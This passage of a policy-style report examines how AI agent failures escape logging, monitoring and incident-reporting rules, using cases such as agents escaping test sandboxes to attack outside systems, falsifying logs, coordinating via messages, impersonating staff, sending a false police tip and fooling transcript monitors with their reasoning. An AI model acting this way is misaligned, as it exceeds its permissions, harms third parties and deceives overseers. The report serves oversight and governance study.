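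Even collections that keep failures tend to omit runs that never finished. Ahmad and colleagues removed runs that reached the step limit, even if the code was correct. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, planned 5,040 runs but could not analyse 1,197 of them (24%) because they crashed or did not complete. Data about failed agents may therefore include few examples of agents that got stuck in a loop.

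Records of cheating can disappear in the same way. Ahmad and colleagues removed runs in which the agent searched the history for answers or changed the tests, which made their collection safer to imitate. But anyone who wants to train a detector for this behaviour, or estimate how often it happens, needs those runs.

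## Failures that are logged but never found

Developers of software agents usually keep the logs of their tests, including failed runs. But a large developer may hold hundreds of millions of these logs, and people have read very few of them, so a failure can go unnoticed for months.

### What a score leaves out

An evaluation log typically contains the task, the settings, every message, every tool call and its output, any recorded reasoning, and a score. A leaderboard shows only the average of the scores.

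The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems show how much gets lost this way. Each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic. In one, a capture-the-flag exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a target computer. It took about 1,880 actions and released harmful software on the public internet, where 15 outside systems ran it. The session timed out while the model was still trying. If the score depended only on whether the model retrieved the secret, this run presumably counted as an ordinary failure, like one in which the model gave up after an hour.

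*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which examines agents across several benchmarks, notes that failures differ widely in their real-world consequences. A travel-booking agent that reports finding no suitable flight and one that books a flight for the wrong date might both score zero, but only the second has spent the customer's money.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that a benchmark task stands in for other work, so it matters whether an agent's success would survive a small change to the harness or the environment. The paper rejects the defence that "a win is a win", which holds that an agent that reaches the goal by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown that it can reach it. According to the paper, this defence confuses evaluation with deployment. That seems right for most purposes. Copying an answer from a leftover file shows some resourcefulness,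 but few real jobs come with such a file.

Logs can also show that the test was at fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a language model grade each transcript for problems with access to tools and services:

| Grade | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|
| 0 | Every required tool worked throughout |
| 1 | Minor or ambiguous signs of a problem |
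| 2 | A clear failure of a tool, which the agent worked around |
| 3 | A required tool was often or always unavailable, and the agent failed as a result |

A grade 3 failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability. But the rubric's list of clear access failures includes an agent that cannot get a tool to work and decides to make something up. A benchmark maintainer would file that run under broken tools, while someone studying honesty would file it under fabrication. A team that searches its logs for only one of these problems may never record the other.

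### Reading transcripts at scale

People cannot read archives of this size. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026 would need almost twelve working years. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading a sample of transcripts, some in full and others only at the start and end. Reviewers can choose runs at random or look for suspicious ones, such as those that hit a step limit or succeeded in surprisingly few steps.

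Random samples usually miss rare events unless they are very large. Anthropic's July review found three incidents across six runs. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have needed to pick about 55,000. Reviewing only suspicious runs takes less reading, but it finds only problems that the reviewer can anticipate and doesn't show how common they are.

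Language models can read many more logs than people can. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used Docent, a tool from the AI oversight lab Transluce, on logs from three benchmarks. The researchers wrote rubrics describing the behaviours they wanted to find, Docent used language models to search the logs for them, and the researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. They found that agents often exploited shortcuts, and that some were unreliable in ways that would be catastrophic in deployment. They also found that a benchmark and the harness running the agent gave conflicting instructions, which can distort a score without anyone noticing.

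Summaries written by such tools do not replace the logs. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that scans long runs and produces reports for people to read, but regenerating a report with excerpts requires the original transcripts. A team that keeps its reports and deletes the transcripts cannot go back to the evidence or search it for something new.

One objection to using language models to read logs is that they can fail in the same ways as the agents they read about. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* answers that even imperfect log analysis provides valuable evidence at a reasonable cost, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. This is a good argument for reading logs, but it gives less support to concluding from them that nothing is wrong.

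### How far to trust the labels

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* checked flagged logs by hand. This measures precision, the share of flags that are correct, but cannot measure how many failures went unflagged.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a certain failure. A model flags 90 of them and 1% of the other transcripts, 1,089 in total. People who check every flag will find that about 8% are correct, but will learn nothing about the ten failures the model missed. If they also read 1,000 unflagged transcripts at random, there is a 90% chance they will find none of the ten.

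Agreement between models and people varies widely, even on a narrow question. In the IBM study of skipped look-ups, one model's search code matched the human labels perfectly, while another model's code raised mostly false alarms.

Finding the step at which a run went wrong is harder still. OpenClawBench marks the earliest harmful step, but people labelled fewer than 2% of its runs. Reviewers may also reasonably disagree about which step it was. In the Mythos 5 run, the model reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on its harmful plan between actions 60 and 69. It noted a sign that the internet was real at action 81, rejected that conclusion at action 82, and carried out the plan at around action 1,400. A reviewer could defend several of these as the point of failure, and the choice matters for training because a developer might correct the plan, the reasoning or the final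 act.

A label also depends on how much of the transcript the reader sees. Anthropic showed each tool output from this run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion at only three points, about 1% of its actions.

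An automated reader can pick up the same bias from the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that check stored transcripts, including the reasoning, for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's written argument that it was in a simulation led them to classify the incident as causing no real harm. A second monitor that reads only actions and tool outputs might help, although it would lack context that sometimes explains an odd-looking action.

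Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify outputs in its analysis, and could not check all the results by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides, and it advises more caution about any single rate. The same caution applies to published claims that some percentage of runs contain a given failure.

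### Anthropic's three searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. By the next day, it had found the three incidents described in its July report. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in storage for about three months.

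To work fast, Anthropic used an "agentic search", which presumably means that an AI agent decided where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to investigate the incidents. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

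Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of sub-agents (agents that carry out part of another agent's task), and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage.

| Search | Transcripts | Incidents found |
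|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | Three |
| August | A set that the July search had missed | A fourth |
| Wider search | about 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | The same four, and no others of similar or worse severity |

A two-stage search is a sensible way to control costs. For example, if an average transcript were 50,000 tokens long (the word fragments that language models process) and reading a million tokens cost $1, Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts would cost $460,000. Reviewing all 481 million would cost about $24 million. However, the two-stage search gave around 472 million transcripts only the coarse check.

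This kind of search can miss a failure because the transcript is not in the collection, the first stage passes over it, or the second-stage reader misjudges it. If collection and the two stages each keep 90% of the failures that reach them, the search finds about 73%. The fourth incident's transcript was apparently not in the collection, so a better second-stage reader would not have found it.

Anthropic at first misjudged the incidents even after finding them. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it thought the models had falsely believed that everything they could reach was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and it described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

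The full transcripts made this correction possible because they let Anthropic restart a model from a chosen point in a run, change its input and observe what it did next. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Replays also cast doubt on the one incident that had seemed to end well. An internal research model had stopped its attack after it identified the target as real. When Anthropic resampled from the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. A reviewer who saw only the original run would have had reason to trust the model too much.

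### What an empty search result can show

The wider search found no other incidents as severe as the four already known. Nobody knows how likely the search was to catch another one, so it is unclear how reassuring this result is.

The best available evidence is that the search found all four known incidents again. If it catches each such incident independently with probability s, it catches all four with probability s⁴, which is about 5% when s is 0.47. Finding all four therefore rules out a very poor search, but is compatible with one that misses half of all severe incidents.

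Even this may be too generous, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, and all four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. An unfamiliar kind of incident could be harder to catch.

The next table shows how many further incidents could exist with at least a 5% chance that the search missed every one:

| Chance of catching each incident | Further incidents that could have gone unfound |
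|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |

The table is based on the assumption that each incident has a separate chance of escaping notice, but a search may miss a whole group of incidents for the same reason. If an agent's reasoning can persuade a reader that nothing is wrong, the reader is likely to miss the cases where that reasoning is most persuasive. A search whose first stage looks for internet access will miss an agent that deletes a colleague's work on an isolated network.

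Reading a random sample of the rejected transcripts would be of limited help. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 472 million and found no incidents, then by the 3/n bound, up to 0.03% of the rejects, or about 140,000 transcripts, could still contain one. The true number is surely far lower, but a sample of that size cannot establish it.

Planted incidents are a better test, especially if they differ from the known cases and are written by people who did not design the search. A different team could also run a second search using other methods. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which at least makes an independent search possible.

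Anthropic has also run automated monitors over recent internal tests of models before their release. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reports finding no case in which a model broke out of its sandboxing tools, the software meant to isolate a test. It did find that models had used faulty configurations, though without compromising any outside system. Many of those runs would probably count as near misses, and without the search they would have stayed in the archive as ordinary tests.

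### The false police tip

An archive search in September 2026 found nothing else as severe, but it did not rule out milder failures, and Anthropic soon disclosed some. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its automated task involved "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

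ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates, mostly from a police statement:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The company's own report dates the notification a day later, to 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

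Throughout the summer, Anthropic presumably had the transcript of this failure, and the police had the tip itself, which had gone to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. They had little chance of recognising it sooner, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty.

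The transcript would also have been easy to overlook. The instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid filling in and sending a form, so a scanner that checked the run against them might have found no violation. The model had also done what the task asked, so a check of the result could have recorded a success.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside cases in which models ran commands on an outside server or reached restricted data. The company considers all of them much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. It believes Claude was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Even if that is right, the false tip could have taken up investigators' time if the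 website had forwarded it, and this was prevented only by a spam folder that Anthropic did not control.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. It has also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Switching off access is the stronger safeguard for now, because the company tested the new tools on cases it already knew about.

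### What deployed agents leave behind

Developers control their own evaluation logs and can keep them as long as they like. Once customers use an agent, far fewer logs may survive, for technical, commercial and legal reasons.

A busy service may store only a random sample of its runs. If it stores 1%, each failure has a 99% chance of leaving no transcript. A type of failure that happens 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of leaving none.

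| Share of runs stored | Chance that 20 failures leave no trace | Failures needed for a 95% chance of storing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 5 |

Someone also has to recognise the stored failure. If reviewers recognise half of the failures in the 1% sample, the chance that nobody learns of any of the 20 failures rises to 90%.

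Random sampling works well for common failures. If one run in a thousand fails and the service handles ten million runs, a 1% sample will contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate and study the causes. Because the sample is random, each stored failure represents about 100 failures. Rare and serious failures need a different rule, such as also storing every run that triggers an alarm. Analysts then have to count the two groups separately, because runs that trigger alarms are not typical. This rule only works if the failure triggers an alarm, and the police tip might not have.

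Developers also lose records of failures when they delete logs too soon. A developer that stores every run but deletes it after a month can study only the failures discovered within that month. Discovery can take much longer. In its test transcripts, Anthropic found the police tip after 72 days, the April incident after about three months and the January incident after at least six. A developer that deleted its transcripts after 60 days would have lost all three before it started looking.

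Some business customers use a model under zero data retention terms, which means the provider does not store their inputs or the model's outputs after processing a request, although contracts differ in their exceptions. A live monitor can still check a run while it happens. For example, the classifier Anthropic built for its test environments can block an action, end the task and alert a person.

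But if a live monitor misses something, the developer cannot run a better monitor over the same transcript a year later, as Anthropic did with its stored tests. The customer may have kept a log, but only of its own runs. A failure that happens once at each of 20 companies may look like an isolated fault to each of them.

Hidden reasoning leaves gaps in logs. Many providers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. The customer's log then shows that an agent deleted a file, but not that the agent had considered whether the file belonged to someone else. The provider may have the reasoning without knowing how the deletion affected the customer's business, so neither party can easily tell whether the agent made a careless mistake or took a deliberate risk.

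A record of the model's full reasoning would narrow this gap but not close it, because, as Anthropic notes, models do not always put everything they are thinking into words. Long runs also involve compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary so that the model can keep working. The Mythos 5 run had two compactions, and the model's answers about whether it might be causing real harm shifted abruptly after the second. A log that kept only the final, compacted context would omit most of the evidence from such a run.

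### The case against keeping everything

Privacy is a strong reason to delete transcripts. An agent that handles email or medical appointments sees passwords, diagnoses and family disputes, including those of people who never agreed to use it. A permanent archive of such runs would attract thieves, and the developer's own staff could misuse it. Some customers also have legal duties to limit who holds their data. If they had to choose between storing everything and storing nothing, many would reasonably choose nothing.

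Storage cost is a weaker reason to discard text than to discard images. Storing 481 million text transcripts of about 200 kilobytes each would take around 96 terabytes, about eleven times as much as the raw recordings of the DROID robot project. A large developer can easily afford that. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen produce many images per run, which can multiply the storage needed. For text, reading usually costs far more than storage, judging by the $24 million estimate.

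Between these extremes, a service can keep a short entry for every run that lists the tools the agent called, any alarms and whether the agent changed anything outside the conversation, but leaves out the customer's text. These entries would show how often agents submit forms or delete records, but not whether a tip was false, since checking that requires the text. For runs that trigger an alarm, the service could ask the customer for permission to keep the full transcript, or the customer could hold it for an agreed period. This would preserve a record of some serious failures, but the developer would still see few of the failures that don't trigger an alarm.

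## What incident databases and reporting rules miss

The false police tip became public because Anthropic found it in its own transcripts and published an account. Researchers outside the company cannot search those transcripts. They depend on public databases, which draw mainly on the news, and on reports that companies file with governments or choose to publish. Few near misses appear in either, and the records rarely show what the agent did step by step.

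### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, two of the best-known public collections, both take their incidents from news articles (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). An event can therefore become an entry only if somebody notices it and realises that an AI system was involved, and a journalist considers it worth a story.

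Incident databases that rely on news reports favour events that are public, harmful and unusual. A $25.6 million fraud committed with the help of AI gets into the news, and so does an AI system that deletes all of a company's code. An airline's AI agent that cancels bookings without checking the dates probably doesn't get into the news, even if it skips the check every day, because honest customers still get what they asked for.

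Some stranger events also go unreported for months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Across May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and the public heard about them only when Anthropic disclosed them in October.

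News reports can also describe an event without its cause. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker. A database editor working from the first announcement could have recorded the harm and the victim, but not the developer, the model or the task.

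The number of entries in an incident database is a poor guide to how often AI agents fail, because it can also rise when journalists take more interest in agents. Measuring what share of incidents a database captures would require a separate count that included unpublished ones.

Wei and Heim write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that these databases lack support from industry and government. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, so the organisations that hold the transcripts contribute little. By contrast, a US database of dam failures uses material from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries that Wei and Heim examined have reporting systems besides independent databases.

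### The information that explains an error

Even a complete list of incidents might not explain them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one in which it braked unexpectedly and one in which it misidentified a stop sign. A database that recorded only the type of harm and a broad technical cause could put both in the same category, even though they would need different fixes.

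One framework divides the causes of an agent's error into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or its harness. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent notices, how it interprets it, what it decides and how it acts. The term "cognitive" does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

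EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Public accounts show that the software failed to block the email and that the model obeyed it. They don't show whether the model mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. A developer who wanted to train the behaviour away would need to know which happened, because the two failures require different training examples.

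Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing private | All inputs and outputs of the model and its harness, including reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| The system | Exact version, links to public documentation, and settings such as the random seed | Training methods and data, evaluation results, and a log of changes to each version |
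| Tools | Name, version, what the agent could do with the tool and what access it needed | Each attempted action, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

To re-run an incident, investigators may also need the harness code and access to the same version of the model. Serious cases could justify giving them both, for example under supervision at the developer's offices.

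The paper acknowledges the cost of storage and the risk to privacy. It suggests that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, then extend that period if an investigation begins or if the agent does risky work such as making purchases. In 2025, Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. The police tip became known only after more than twice the default period.

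### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, handed the system to NASA to run. Wei and Heim call the ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by a body that isn't a regulator. They argue that people trust it partly because NASA has no power over airlines.

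NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to the public database. A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or the suspension of a licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who mistakenly lands on the wrong runway without causing an accident therefore has a good reason to report it honestly.

The scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but this figure doesn't measure how often accidents or near misses happen. If pilots turn onto the wrong taxiway 2,000 times in one year and report 10% of the cases, the scheme receives 200 reports. If a campaign encourages reporting the next year, and pilots report 40% of 1,000 cases, it receives 400, so reports double even though errors halve. The protection also affects the mix of reports, because a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to file a report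 than one who noticed a hazard but broke no rule.

The reports can show that a problem exists and how it develops. A few similar accounts of a confusing sign may be enough to get it replaced, even if nobody knows how many pilots misread it.

AI developers could partly improve on this because an agent's runs usually leave logs. A developer could report both how many near misses it found and how many runs it searched. If it also used a fixed definition of a near miss and checked how many the search missed, it could calculate the rate of near misses per run.

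Aviation's reporting incentives are harder to copy because they protect individuals who might lose a licence, whereas an engineer who reports an AI agent's near miss mainly puts their employer at risk. Wei and Heim warn against using one system both to learn from failures and to punish them, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They find that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest that governments may need separate ones.

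### The reporting rules in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition in state law, which FindLaw reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it leads to death, injury or similar harm
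- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Only its rule on deception covers events that have not yet harmed anyone, so the law leaves out nearly all near misses.

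A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Searching old transcripts thoroughly may therefore create reporting duties that a developer would not have if it never searched them.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish an anonymised summary of them each year. Members of the public can also report incidents through the office's confidential portal, which is described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

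New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires the same information about each incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are also exempt from public records law. The incidents it lists involve death, injury or large losses, so most near misses seem to fall outside this law too.

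In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's law for defining its scope by the resources used to train a model. They would consider how independently an agent acts, where it works and which tools it can use. They also point out that the developer of an open-weight model often cannot see what happens when other people run it, and recommend collecting reports from every company in the supply chain.

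The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss does not qualify. The code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, asked for the chain of events behind an incident and a root cause analysis. That is more detail than California's "short and plain statement", but it still applies only after serious harm.

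The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 have the broadest coverage, but they are voluntary. They cover incidents and near misses in training, evaluation and use. Separate practices cover keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. According to Hoefer, the guidance sets up channels for reporting near misses and calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agent did.

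| Rules | Status | Near misses | Events in training or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only some cases of deception | Covered if they meet the definition, except deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Mostly excluded | Reports must say whether internal use was involved |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | Not "serious incidents" | Unclear when the model is not yet on the market |
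| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Included | Included |

The federal position may soon change. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The supporting methods are still being developed, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas for future work.

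### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had disabled the filters that would have kept the models from hacking, so that it could measure their full ability. The test ran in a closed environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

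The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production database using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test.

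The evaluation organisation METR later found that the agents had left messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 took part in the attack.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the parts of the definition that require harm did not apply.

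It is harder to tell whether the rule on deception applies. The law excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Falsifying logs looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. But METR published its findings in late August, after the hearing, and the deception would also have had to be evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law gives no simple way to judge.

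OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but this does not show that the AI Act required it to. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Under the federal practices, the breakout would clearly count as an incident because the agents left the environment that defined their task, but OpenAI could still have chosen not to report it.

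The public therefore learned the details from the companies and from outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI had invited. The investigators examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew and when.

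*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before deciding how to regulate them. But a rule that requires reports mainly after catastrophic harm misses the failures that might give warning of it. The paper concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

California's first annual summary will be an early test of how much the state's reporting rules miss. In November, the governor's office referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the summary lists few incidents or none, the reporting threshold will be a more likely explanation than an absence of failures.

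### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposes changes to the US state laws and the EU rules. Most of its recommendations address a gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed:

| Recommendation | Relevant gap |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Even a completed break-in fell below California's threshold |
| Include events in training, evaluation and internal use | The attack began in an internal test |
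| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face stopped the attack before anyone linked it to OpenAI |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The agents had falsified parts of their logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies may fear that a report will be used against them |
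| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons | EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely |

The recommendation on preserving data matters most for training or testing agents on these failures, because a government that widens its reporting rules later still cannot recover deleted transcripts. Extending the rules to near misses would add more cases, but it would require a definition that companies apply consistently.

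California may adopt some of these ideas. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced state recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

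### Two voluntary reports

Some organisations publish their near misses even though no law requires them to. On 13 November 2026, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI each published an account of the same events. Neely (2026) summarises both accounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*.

In October, Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for benchmark answers that were not there. They looked for hidden pages, impersonated Epoch staff and tried an SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a local copy of the site. Twice, the agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to it.

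The incident harmed nobody and would not come close to California's threshold, and a journalist would have had little chance of discovering it. Trajectory Labs also described its own mistakes, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. It might never have disclosed that gap under a law that required only a short description of the agent's behaviour. A possible remedy is Epoch AI's three proposed minimum standards for evaluators, which are to obtain consent from the owners of the systems involved, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

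Neely argues that voluntary reports like these can build a safety record before governments regulate, much as insurers inspected ships and electrical equipment before the law required it. In this case, each organisation knew the other would publish.

That pressure depends on a second party. If the agents had attacked another computer inside Trajectory Labs, nobody outside would have known. Both organisations also had reputational reasons to be open, as Neely acknowledges. Companies that publish voluntarily probably differ from those that don't, so a collection of such reports cannot show which company's agents are safest, and may even make the most candid company look the most dangerous.

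Companies can also share information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about weaknesses in AI models, unauthorised access to them and dangerous new capabilities. In 2025, it was unclear how much the companies used the agreement. An agent's ordinary errors would probably fall outside all three categories.

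### Objections to wider reporting

A candid report can create legal risk. Hoefer points out that a description of what failed, and of when engineers found out, can help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but it can also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. In 2026, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly sought documents about safety incidents. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise it to write less down.

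The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports in good faith. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI suggests piloting the idea first, which seems wise because the effects depend on what the protection covers. If it covers the incident itself, a careless company could report every failure and avoid paying for any of them. If it covers only the report, injured people could still sue using other evidence, but the company might still fear that its report would lead them to that evidence.

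Aviation reporting rules protect people who report unintentional mistakes, but not those involved in accidents or crimes. An AI scheme could similarly protect people who report near misses and leave harmful incidents to the courts. It would also help if the body receiving these reports had no power to punish.

A full account of the Hugging Face attack would also raise a security concern, because it would include the flaw that let the models out, which other attackers could use. Wei and Heim distinguish between information about security weaknesses, which can be risky to share, and information about safety hazards, which people need in order to learn. The two overlap in an incident like this one, but a company can describe how its agents came to attack an outside system without publishing the code they used. It can also give the technical details to a government agency in confidence and publish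 them after the flaw is fixed. This would delay disclosure but need not prevent it.

The practical objection to a broad rule is that it would produce too many trivial reports. In the IBM study of airline agents, between 8% and 17% of runs with a state-changing action contained a near miss. At those rates, a large service with a million such runs a day would have 80,000 to 170,000 near misses a day, about the number of reports aviation's scheme receives in a year. No agency could read them all, and the serious ones would be hard to find.

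A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* criticises the law for still requiring large developers to file quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, even when nothing has changed. It warns that the filings could become a formality unless the state analyses the information and shares what it learns.

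These are good arguments against a separate report for every near miss, but they don't justify the present thresholds. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company is not trivial. A workable rule could require individual reports of serious breaches, such as an agent's escape from its test environment, and periodic counts of common near misses. Each count would need to come with the number of runs searched, the definition used and a few full examples. Companies could report anything else voluntarily.

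### From a report to a trajectory

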